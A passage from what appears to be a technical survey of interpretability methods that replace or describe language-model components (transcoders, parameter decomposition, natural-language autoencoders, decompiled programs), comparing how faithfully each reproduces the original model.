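In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) make the most direct comparison of dense and weight-sparse circuits. They trained models with about 416 million parameters, between 0% and 90% of them set to zero, to predict steps in simple logical proofs. Circuits from a dense model and a 75% sparse one shared few groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than chance. Much of their apparently large overlap in attention heads came from how the researchers broke ties between heads with equal scores. The same mechanism might also be in different places in separately trained models, so low overlap is only weak evidence that their mechanisms differ.

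Sheng and Fu also compared proofs that use one rule with proofs that combine several. The circuits for combined proofs contained parts absent from the single-rule circuits. In a sparse model, removing those parts reduced accuracy on the combined proofs but left the single-rule proofs largely intact. Joining the single-rule circuits would therefore miss the parts that combine the rules, even in a model trained to have sparse connections.

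## Replacing layers with learned sparse components

The circuits in the previous sections consist of a model's own heads, neurons and weights. Researchers can also train a new network, with units designed to be easier to interpret, to imitate part of a model, and then run the model with the new network in place of that part. They can then inspect every active unit in the substituted layers and try to name it. However, replacing many layers together still greatly reduces accuracy, and a substitute that matches the original's outputs may compute them differently.

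### From autoencoders to transcoders

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector $h$ from the model and rebuilds it from a few active units, known as latents:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $z$ holds one number per latent, and each latent adds its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, scaled by that number, to the output. There are far more latents than coordinates in $h$, but a penalty during training keeps nearly all of them at zero for any one token. The function $\sigma$ helps with this. JumpReLU, a common choice, zeroes every value below a learned threshold and leaves the rest unchanged.

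A transcoder uses the same equations with a different target. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes it as taking an MLP layer's input and predicting that layer's output. An autoencoder can help show what a vector contains at one point in the model, but not how the next MLP layer transforms it. A transcoder performs that transformation in the MLP's place, so researchers can trace how one latent affects another without going through the MLP's own neurons.

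At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the latents' activations $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

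The reason for using cross-layer transcoders is that models often strengthen the same signal in several consecutive layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary per-layer transcoders produced a path of length seven consisting entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer version merged these into latents in the first layer.

Training minimises the error in every layer's output plus a penalty for active latents:

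$$\sum_\ell \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell,i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\,a_i^\ell\big)$$

Here $y^\ell$ is the real MLP output, and $W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell$ is all the output vectors of latent $i$ joined end to end. Tanh levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts active latents. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

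### Running the replacement without help

Even one substitution can substantially increase a model's loss. When OpenAI tested an autoencoder in GPT-4 in 2024, the loss rose to the level expected from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of their 18-layer model at once with a transcoder. In this full replacement model, attention runs as usual, but the latents read a residual stream that contains the transcoder's earlier outputs instead of those of the original MLP layers.

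With the largest transcoder, the replacement's most probable next token matched the original model's on 50% of a set of varied text samples. The researchers included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure isn't the agreement rate on ordinary text, which has many easier tokens. It also comes from the research model, not Haiku. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still gives about 50% as the result for a complete replacement.

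The transcoder looks better when each layer's output is compared with that of the original layer. The normalised reconstruction error was 11.5% in the 18-layer model, with an average of 88 active latents per token, and 21.7% in Haiku, with an average of 235.

The two results are compatible because errors build up across layers. An error in the first layer's output changes the residual stream that the second layer's latents take as input. These latents were not trained on such inputs, and their output is then slightly wrong even if it would have been accurate on the correct input. Suppose each of 17 layers adds an error equal to 1% of the residual vector's size, all in the same direction. If the errors only add up, the total is 17%. If each layer also enlarges the existing error by 10%, the total is about 41%.

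Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, measured the problem in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They trained two sets of per-layer transcoders to match the model's final predictions. During training, transcoders in the first set received the original model's residual stream, while those in the second received a stream containing the errors of earlier transcoders. They then tested each set with both kinds of input, with all four MLP layers replaced. The table shows the increase in loss in nats.

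| Inputs during training | Tested on original inputs | Tested on inputs with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| With earlier errors | 1.6–2.2 at best and worst | 0.32 at best |

Training transcoders on inputs that contain errors from earlier layers makes the full replacement much better, but these transcoders do badly on the original inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that they learn to compensate for one another's mistakes instead of imitating their own layers. A small performance gap can therefore come from joint training that makes the individual parts less faithful. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

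Transcoders trained one layer at a time were more robust. Inserting only one raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 nats, and inserting all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99 nats, somewhat more than the sum of the separate increases.

### Adding the error back

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues use a local replacement model. They first run the original model on the prompt and record the transcoder's error at every layer and position. They then add that error back as a constant:

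$$y^\ell = \hat{y}^\ell + e^\ell, \qquad e^\ell = y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$$

The local replacement also fixes the attention patterns and layer-normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. It then reproduces every activation and logit exactly.

This match is guaranteed, so it does not measure the transcoder's quality. A transcoder that always output zero would match just as well, because the error term would contain the entire MLP output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match also holds only for the prompt in question, because the error terms are specific to one input. Running the local replacement on a new text would require running the original model on that text first.

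Fixing attention and normalisation simplifies the remaining interactions, because the input to each latent becomes a weighted sum of the outputs of earlier latents, the token embeddings and the error terms. Researchers can draw these contributions as an attribution graph, in which each edge shows how much one node adds to another. Error terms appear as nodes with no inputs, so researchers cannot trace an effect back any further than these nodes.

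Two scores measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of nodes' inputs that comes from latents or tokens, weighted by each node's influence on the answer. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that starts at the prompt's tokens and passes through latents, rather than starting at an error node.

For a prompt ending in "Examiner interviews are available via", the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Per-layer transcoders had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Their longer paths probably explain much of the difference. If 80% of the input at every step comes from known sources, a two-step path retains 64% of the influence and a four-step path 41%. On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path length was 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder and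 3.7 with per-layer ones.

More recent open-source transcoders score higher. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The replacement score describes a graph whose output is correct by construction, and it leaves out the errors that would build up if the transcoder ran alone. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that the full replacement has 80% of the original model's ability.

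Error nodes make some graphs almost useless. When Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for malware, it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal latents.

Holding attention patterns fixed causes a separate problem that better transcoders wouldn't solve. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The attribution graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed to the prediction, but not that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt", which is how an induction head works. Even a full replacement that matched the original perfectly would still contain ordinary attention layers that nobody had explained.

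### Testing the inside of the replacement

Because the local replacement always gives the same output as the original model, researchers have to disturb it to learn whether it works the same way. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to activations in both models and compared the effects on later layers. One layer after the change, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders were no better on this test and in some respects worse, even though they reconstructed activations more accurately.

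In another experiment, the researchers turned off single latents and measured the effect on later ones in the original model. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graphs predicted. This is reasonably good evidence that the graphs identify important connections, though the experiment covered only 20 prompts and short ranges of layers.

Individual confirmations can be weaker evidence than they appear. When attention is fixed, a direct connection between two latents is almost certain to pass the test, because the experiment measures the same linear effect that the researchers used to draw the edge. Only the effects further along the path could prove the graph wrong. The researchers also often had to set latents to negative values, rather than zero, to change the model's answer. They suspect this is because their latents capture only part of each mechanism.

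### Matching outputs by another route

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that matching outputs can't distinguish between two mechanisms that behave alike. So an explanation of a transcoder applies to the layer it replaces only if the two work in the same way. Causal scrubbing faces the same objection.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a small example in which they do not. The original is a layer that takes the absolute value of each of its inputs, which it can do with two units per input:

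$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. A transcoder trained on varied inputs learns almost exactly these units. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs the same vector, $p = (1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$. The transcoder learned an extra latent that recognises $p$ and outputs all of it:

$$p\cdot\text{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x - b)$$

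Using one latent for the whole input $p$ lowers the sparsity penalty, since $p$ would otherwise need three. The output for $p$ is still correct, but the original layer has no unit that responds to $p$ as a whole.

The new latent and the original layer respond differently to small changes in the input. With the invented values $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the latent correctly outputs $(1,1,1)$ for $p$. If the first input rises to 1.1, the original layer outputs $(1.1, 1, 1)$, but the latent outputs $(1.1, 1.1, 1.1)$. The two therefore have different Jacobians, the matrices of how much each output changes with each input.

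Cross-layer transcoders can also merge steps that the original carries out one after another. In 2026, researchers showed this with a hand-built model of two MLP layers. Its four inputs are each 1 or −1, and it should output 1 only if $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer checks the two pairs:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

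The second layer combines the checks as $\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$. With enough pressure towards sparsity, a cross-layer transcoder reproduced everything perfectly without activating any second-layer latents. Its first-layer latents wrote the final answer directly, so its circuit had one step instead of the real circuit's two.

A formula that behaves this way adds up four terms, one for each choice of signs:

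$$\sum_{\pm,\pm}\text{ReLU}\big(\pm(a-b)\pm(c-d)-3\big)$$

The one-step explanation's formula agrees with the model on all 16 valid inputs, but it can be wrong on inputs outside the training set. For example, when $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, the model outputs 1 and the formula outputs 0.

The training penalty encourages this kind of shortcut. If one latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, the combined length is only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, whereas two separate latents writing one such vector each would have a total of 2. Extending an early latent therefore adds less to the penalty than activating a later one. The same researchers found a related pattern in GPT-2 small, where the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every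 layer. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since nobody knows the true circuits in GPT-2.

Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a possible case of this. On the Copenhagen prompt, the per-layer graph contains latents for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforce each other over several layers. The simpler cross-layer graph does not show this interaction. If the interaction also occurs in the original model, the cross-layer graph omits part of that model's computation.

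### How much the objection matters

Olah partially defends per-layer transcoders on the grounds that each one has to predict the correct output after a single nonlinear step, which leaves little room for a method different from the original model's. This defence is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, because a latent can predict the result of several of the original model's steps at once.

He also tested a remedy, which adds the difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss:

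$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\rVert_F^2$$

In the absolute-value example, this removed the latent for $p$, but some other latents were still slightly wrong. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and doesn't think a transcoder should match the Jacobian perfectly. If a model spreads each concept over many neurons, its Jacobian will also contain small effects from unrelated concepts that share those neurons.

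Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) provide evidence in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that the problem extends to real models. They looked for transcoder latents whose read and write directions both closely match those of a single neuron. In late layers of Gemma 3, these latents account for 58% of all activations in the 1-billion-parameter model and 83% in the 27-billion-parameter model. These latents match the MLP's Jacobian much better than the other latents do.

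Neuron-like latents are more likely to reappear when researchers retrain a transcoder from a different random start. In a Gemma transcoder with 32,000 latents, 9,800 had a close match in a second run, and 7,600 of those also matched a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that neuron-like latents may be the only consistent structure that transcoders learn from an MLP. That seems too strong for their widest transcoder, which has a million latents, because fewer than half of the 22,000 latents that reappeared matched a neuron.

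The same paper shows that lower reconstruction error doesn't always mean better predictions. The researchers kept only the most active neurons in each layer, around 50 in their preferred setting, and passed the result through a trained linear map. This substitute had a much higher reconstruction error than the transcoders, but its predictions had a lower KL divergence from the original model's. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the researchers trained the map partly to reduce KL divergence. Still, it suggests that transcoders use some of their capacity for details that hardly affect the model's output.

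Transcoders remain better at representing very specific concepts. In a search for units that respond to 1,500 particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while neurons almost never did. So an MLP's own neurons may make a better partial model, even though transcoder latents are easier to name.

### Splitting the weights themselves

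Parameter decomposition avoids training a different kind of network. It splits each of the model's weight matrices into a sum of very simple matrices:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each subcomponent $u_c v_c^\top$ reads one direction of the input, $v_c$, and writes one direction of the output, $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ is the part of the original matrix that the subcomponents leave out, and training keeps it small. With all the subcomponents and $\Delta$ switched on, their sum is exactly the original matrix. The aim is to find subcomponents such that the model needs only a few of them for any one token.

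A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers multiply each subcomponent by

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

A subcomponent with importance value $g_c = 1$ stays fully on, while one with $g_c = 0$ can take any strength from off to fully on, depending on $r_c$. Training reduces the KL divergence between the masked and original models' predictions and penalises high importance values.

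The methods differ in how they choose $r_c$. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced random draws and recovered known mechanisms in toy models. Bushnaq and colleagues added an adversary that adjusts the $r_c$ to do as much damage as possible. They found that training with random values alone left combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that made the predictions worse than random guesses.

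Requiring the model to work with every combination of unimportant subcomponents switched on or off is much stricter than requiring it to work with all of them off. Under the weaker requirement, a decomposition could have a separate subcomponent for every training example and use only that one when the example appears. It would reproduce the outputs perfectly without explaining anything about the model. The stricter requirement rules this out because the subcomponents for other examples may also be on.

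The condition also addresses the problem Mondorf and colleagues encountered when they combined circuits. If $S_1$ is sufficient for one input and $S_2$ for another, their union should work on both, because the components added from $S_2$ count as unimportant for the first input and must not disrupt the model's behaviour on that input.

### Results on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to all 24 attention and MLP matrices of their four-layer model, leaving out the embeddings. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they allowed for, about 10,000 remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 per token. The table shows the loss without the remainder $\Delta$ and, in the last column, how far the original model was through training when it had the same loss.

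| Active subcomponents | Loss (nats) | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones fully on, others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With only the selected subcomponents active, the gap is 0.23 nats, which means the typical probability of the correct token falls by about a fifth. That is a good result for a partial model that covers both attention and MLP layers and uses 2% of the available subcomponents at a time. The training equivalent of 11.8% looks much worse, as it usually does when the gap in loss is small.

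Bushnaq and colleagues knew of a comparable figure for only one other method, the GPT-4 autoencoder. Its 10% came from replacing the activations at one point in the model, while their own figure covers the whole network. But GPT-4 is vastly larger, and the comparison assumes that both models used their training compute with similar efficiency.

The decomposition also degraded less than transcoders when the test conditions changed. With only the MLP layers masked, it raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 nats whether or not the inputs contained earlier errors. This is more than the 0.23 nats for all 24 matrices, so the two evaluations probably differ in other ways. The best transcoders still raised the loss less under the conditions they were trained for.

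The adversarial results are less encouraging. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful values of $r_c$, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would score at most 10.8, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents make the predictions worse than uniform guessing.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness would be too strict a requirement. Many inactive circuits may each add a little noise that normally cancels out, and an adversary could keep only the noise that pushes in one direction. They limit this by making the adversary use the same values for a whole batch of texts, but they can't yet say how much robustness is enough. They also expect that better training could achieve considerably more robustness.

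In the forum post that introduced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers called the approach more or less ready for models that people care about. They also said that their results cast doubt on most subnetworks found without an adversary, which would include the bigram subnetworks. The first claim is less convincing than the second, because their own decomposition fails under a longer adversarial search and varies between runs. The average similarity between the closest subcomponents from two runs was 0.28, where 1 is identical, though it was only 0.01 for untrained subcomponents.

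The network that selects the subcomponents also complicates running the partial model by itself. It takes the original model's activations as input, so the original has to run first. It can also use later tokens to select which subcomponents are active at an earlier one. Nobody has explained how it makes these selections, and based on the dimensions in the paper, it has more than 400 million parameters, compared with 28 million in the matrices it selects from.

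Bushnaq and colleagues traced how subcomponents influence one another in a few behaviours, such as closing brackets and choosing a pronoun. They point out that the resulting graphs can't produce an output without the model. A graph shows that one subcomponent affects another, but not the function that connects them. To find that function, researchers would have to describe how subcomponents interact in an MLP's nonlinear units, and the paper contains only a preliminary study of this.

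## Rebuilding parts from written descriptions and rules

Transcoder latents are meant to be easy to describe in words. If the descriptions are good enough, a reader should be able to use them to work out which latents are active in a new text without running the transcoder's encoder. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tested this on one MLP layer of Pythia 160M and found that the result was about as bad as deleting the layer's output.

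### One sentence per latent

They trained a transcoder to imitate the model's sixth MLP layer. It has 32,768 latents, of which 32 are active for any one token, and a linear map that carries some information straight from input to output. A language model read passages in which each latent was active and wrote one sentence about what they had in common. To run the layer from these sentences, the researchers then took the following steps:

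1. They gave a second model, Llama 3 8B, a passage and the sentence for one latent, and asked for a number from 0 to 9 for how well the last token fitted the sentence.
2. They averaged the possible answers, weighted by the probability Llama gave to each.
3. They repeated this for all 32,768 latents, rescaled the scores and kept the 32 highest.
4. They passed these values to the transcoder's decoder and put its output back into Pythia in place of the MLP layer's.

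The written descriptions replace only the encoder. Each latent's output to the residual stream is still a list of numbers, so even a perfect score would have left half of the layer without a description.

The original model had a loss of 3.19 nats on the test passages. To make the increases easier to judge, Paulo and Belrose compared them with the losses of earlier Pythia checkpoints. The checkpoints' losses on these passages did not fall steadily during training, so the percentages are rough.

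| What supplies the layer's output | Equivalent share of training data |
|---|---|
| Original MLP layer | 100% |
| Transcoder with its real activations | About 25% |
| Transcoder with all activations simulated from sentences | 10–15% |
| Nothing (output set to zero) | Similar to the simulated version |
| Simulated activations without rescaling | Close to an untrained model |

Using the transcoder in just one layer already makes the model much worse, before any written descriptions are used. Paulo and Belrose didn't try to simulate every layer because they expected that to make the model unusable.

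Another experiment simulated only some of the latents and kept the real activations for the rest. Simulating the latents with the best-scoring descriptions gave a loss only slightly lower than switching those latents off. Simulating randomly chosen latents gave a higher loss than switching them off, probably because wrong activations disrupt later layers.

### False alarms

Most of the errors come from latents that should be inactive. Specificity is the share of inactive latents that the simulator correctly marks as inactive, and sensitivity is the share of active latents that it correctly marks as active. For any one token, 32,736 latents should be inactive, so a simulator with 99% specificity would wrongly mark about 327 of them as active. That is about ten times the number of latents that should be active.

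The measured specificity was about 80%, which means roughly 6,500 false alarms per token. Even if the simulator found all 32 active latents, only about 1 in 200 of the latents it marked would be right. Reducing false alarms to 32 per token would require a specificity of 99.9%.

In a blog post for EleutherAI, the same researchers reported a similar problem in Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder with 131,000 latents, about 50 of them active at a time. Predictions based on the sentences were correct for 42% of the active latents and 90% of the inactive ones, so about 13,000 inactive latents were wrongly predicted to be active. When the researchers accepted only predictions made with more than 99.9% confidence, about 170 latents were still predicted to be active, and these included hardly any of the truly active ones.

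Misses were less of a problem, since keeping only the most active fifth of the latents gave a KL divergence of the same order of magnitude as keeping them all. But missing some of the strongest latents could raise it above 10 nats. The sentences also predicted how active a latent would be poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between predicted and real values.

Replacing the simulator, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with a 70-billion-parameter one raised sensitivity only from 42% to 44%. Telling the smaller model how well each sentence had scored in earlier tests raised sensitivity to 58%. This suggests that the sentences are too vague, though both simulators are weak by current standards. Paulo and Belrose suggest writing more specific sentences by contrasting very similar latents.

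### What rescaling can and can't repair

The rescaling step is called quantile normalisation. Llama's raw scores were far too high on the whole, so the researchers replaced each score with the real activation of the same rank:

$$\hat{a} = F_{\text{true}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{pred}}(s)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the raw score for one latent, $F_{\text{pred}}(s)$ is the share of that latent's scores that are no higher than $s$, and $F_{\text{true}}^{-1}$ gives the latent's real activation at the same quantile. If a latent is active for 0.1% of tokens, only the top 0.1% of its scores stay above zero.

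In an invented example with ten passages, the latent is active in two, B at 3.0 and C at 1.0. Llama gives every passage a positive score, with A highest, then B, then C. Quantile normalisation assigns 3.0 to A, 1.0 to B and zero to the rest. This reduces the false alarms from eight to one, but the simulator now misses C and gives B 1.0 instead of 3.0.

The method always preserves the order of the scores, so it can't help when Llama ranks the wrong passage first. It corrects how often a latent is active but not where. In the experiment, it greatly increased specificity but greatly reduced sensitivity.

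It also needs a lot of data. An average latent is active for about one token in a thousand, so a sample of 10,000 passages contains only about ten active cases. Results were much worse with 1,000 passages. When the researchers matched the scores to the real activations on the test passages, the simulated layer did better than zeros, but a partial model running on its own would not have those activations. They expect 100,000 passages to bring a similar improvement without them, but 10,000 already required 327 million predictions.

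### Rules based on word counts

Researchers can also try to describe a model's behaviour directly, without describing its parts. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) used rules based on how often sequences of tokens occur in the training data. One rule might predict the next token from the last three, while another might ignore the middle one so that more passages in the training data match. The paper found that a model's most probable next token often matches the prediction of some simple rule of this kind.

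This result is weaker than it sounds because the "optimal" rule for each context is the one whose prediction is closest to the model's own, so adding more rules can never make the match worse. The rules also can't replace the model, since choosing between them requires running it first. A bigram subnetwork runs on its own, although it uses only one rule.

### Models that are programs from the start

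*Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) restricted the model so that software could translate it into readable Python code after training. Attention heads in these models follow explicit matching rules, and MLP layers act as lookup tables. The paper reported good solutions to several tasks but found that training worked less well on longer inputs and often produced needlessly complicated programs.

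The translation should be exact, but only for the final, discrete version of the model. Early in training, a head can read a mixture of several variables, and training gradually narrows this to one. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) found that this step can greatly reduce the model's accuracy. Partway through training, one model gave completely correct answers to 90.5% of addition problems, but the code extracted from it at the same point got only 14.2% right.

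They also found that the usual accuracy figures count single tokens, which hides how often the whole answer is wrong. These are the results for their best models on five of nine tasks:

| Task | Tokens correct | Complete answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Counting how often each value appears | 100% | 100% |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Addition with hints | 91.5% | 39.7% |
| Ranking values by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% |
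| Addition | 75.1% | 2.7% |

A perfect score on a test sample didn't guarantee a correct program. Given seven copies of the number 4, the counting program output "six" at every position. Its code showed that it counted to seven correctly but could not output "seven", because the training data had never required that answer. After Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts, five retrained models were right on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven values. Checking every input gives much stronger evidence than any average over a sample, but it is feasible only for very small problems.

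The code was less helpful for explaining ranking by frequency. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the program should output 4, 3, 1, but it output 4, 4, 1. It counted the 4s correctly, then multiplied that count by learned weights that lowered the score of "3" by 8.6 and the score of "4" by only 1.4, so "4" came second as well as first. Lee and colleagues could explain this mistake but not the ranking method as a whole, because the code, though readable line by line, depends on a table of numbers that nobody understands.

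### Decompiling an ordinary transformer

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, started from transformers with no such restrictions. RASP is a family of small programming languages whose operations correspond to what attention and MLP layers do. The researchers' method has two main stages:

1. They rewrite the whole model as a program, with a separate variable for every path that information can take through the layers. This is exact if each layer normalisation can become a fixed linear operation.
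2. They remove every line that isn't needed to reproduce the model's predictions, then try to replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple ones from a library, such as "attend to the previous position".

The first stage produces very long programs. It turned a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string into 16,201,616 lines of code, which the second stage reduced to three. The three-line program averages the characters in the string to get the frequency of each, then uses those frequencies to set the logits.

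A program counted as successful if its top prediction matched the model's at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs. This is stricter than ordinary top-1 agreement. For ten-token outputs with independent errors, it would require agreement on about 99% of individual tokens.

Success depended on whether the model, trained on inputs of up to about 50 tokens, could handle longer test inputs of up to 150 tokens.

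| Type of task | Models that handled longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Models that did not | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as balanced brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

This is the best result so far for replacing a whole trained model with something a person can read. The programs take any input for their task, whereas circuits usually apply to one type of prompt. Some of the programs also match earlier explanations. For example, the program for copying a string with no repeated tokens is an induction circuit, which the method found without any hint.

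The models are tiny, though, and each does one artificial task. Some programs contain functions that matched nothing in the library, so the researchers had to interpret them by looking at examples. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a short program could express a whole language model, because language models are trained on such varied data. They find it more plausible that language models contain short programs for particular tasks, but have not tested this.

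### Passing an activation through text

A more recent method writes a new description for every activation instead of one sentence per latent. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes two language models trained together at Anthropic. The verbaliser receives a residual-stream vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor predicts the vector from that text alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is accurate.

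They measure accuracy as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

where $h$ is the original vector, $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average vector. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. That is impressive for a few hundred words of English, but it doesn't show how well the model would predict text with $\hat{h}$ in place of $h$.

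Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did put text back into the model in a few experiments. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, reconstructed vectors from the old and new texts, and added the difference to the original activation. The edit worked about half the time.

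Adding a difference to the activation is a much easier test than replacing it, because the original vector still contains everything the text leaves out. Replacing the whole vector with one reconstructed from the edited text did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) used edited descriptions to shorten the reasoning of a small Qwen3 model. At 35 points in one solution, the model was about to express doubt with a word such as "Wait". Vitenko replaced the part of each description that predicted the doubt with a prediction that the solution would continue, then averaged the differences into a single direction. Adding this direction at paragraph breaks shortened answers to school maths problems by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

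The experiment shows that text can produce a useful change, but not that the descriptions were accurate. Vitenko did not test whether generic sentences, written without looking at any activation, would have worked as well. The autoencoder explained 63% of the variance on web and chat text but only 30% on reasoning text, which the experiment used.

### Text in place of all the layers

In a forum post, Hao proposed natural language transcoders, which describe in text how a vector changes between two points in a model. This work comes closest to a full substitution test. In the first experiment, the two points were before and after all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, so the text had to convey everything the layers added.

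The reconstructed change explained 50% of the variance. When it replaced the real change, the most probable next token matched the original model's 29.5% of the time, up from 11.9% before the joint training. The KL divergence was 2.22 nats, so tokens sampled from the original model typically had about one-ninth of their original probability in the reconstruction.

Hao also checked 100 descriptions by hand. Only 20 gave both a plausible prediction for the context and correct information about which tokens the layers had made more or less likely. In 24, both were wrong. Even a correct description may explain little. For example, "the next token is probably 'of'" helps to reconstruct the final vector but doesn't explain how the model arrived at "of".

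None of these systems could run without the original model, because the verbaliser needs the real activation to write anything. Paulo and Belrose's sentences were much less accurate, but they stayed the same throughout and didn't require the original layer's output for each new text.

### When false descriptions reconstruct well

A description can be false even when it allows accurate reconstruction. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the training objective scores two claims equally if they lead to the same reconstruction, so it doesn't penalise a false one. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked descriptions from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims had no support in the source text or contradicted it. Given a passage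 about the singer Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, an autoencoder they trained themselves produced a description with several invented names.

The descriptions still contained useful information. Another model that saw only the description picked the real continuation of the text out of ten options at least 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders on three models, a combined index of unsupported claims and writing faults rose as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims. Both checks compare the descriptions with the source text, so neither can show whether a claim about the model's internal computation is true.

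*Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*, an independent version of the method, shows that the text can leave out information in the original activations even when the reconstruction is good. The reconstructed vector was close enough to identify the original among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But for multiplication problems with two-digit answers, the text never contained the exact answer, although a linear classifier could read the answer's first digit from the same activations every time.

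More training doesn't reliably fix this. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) took descriptions of a model's activations just before it answered a maths problem and tested whether they mentioned a plausible method. Scores rose early in training and then fell, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser may drop information about the method in favour of details that reduce reconstruction error more.

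## What a performance gap says about completeness of understanding

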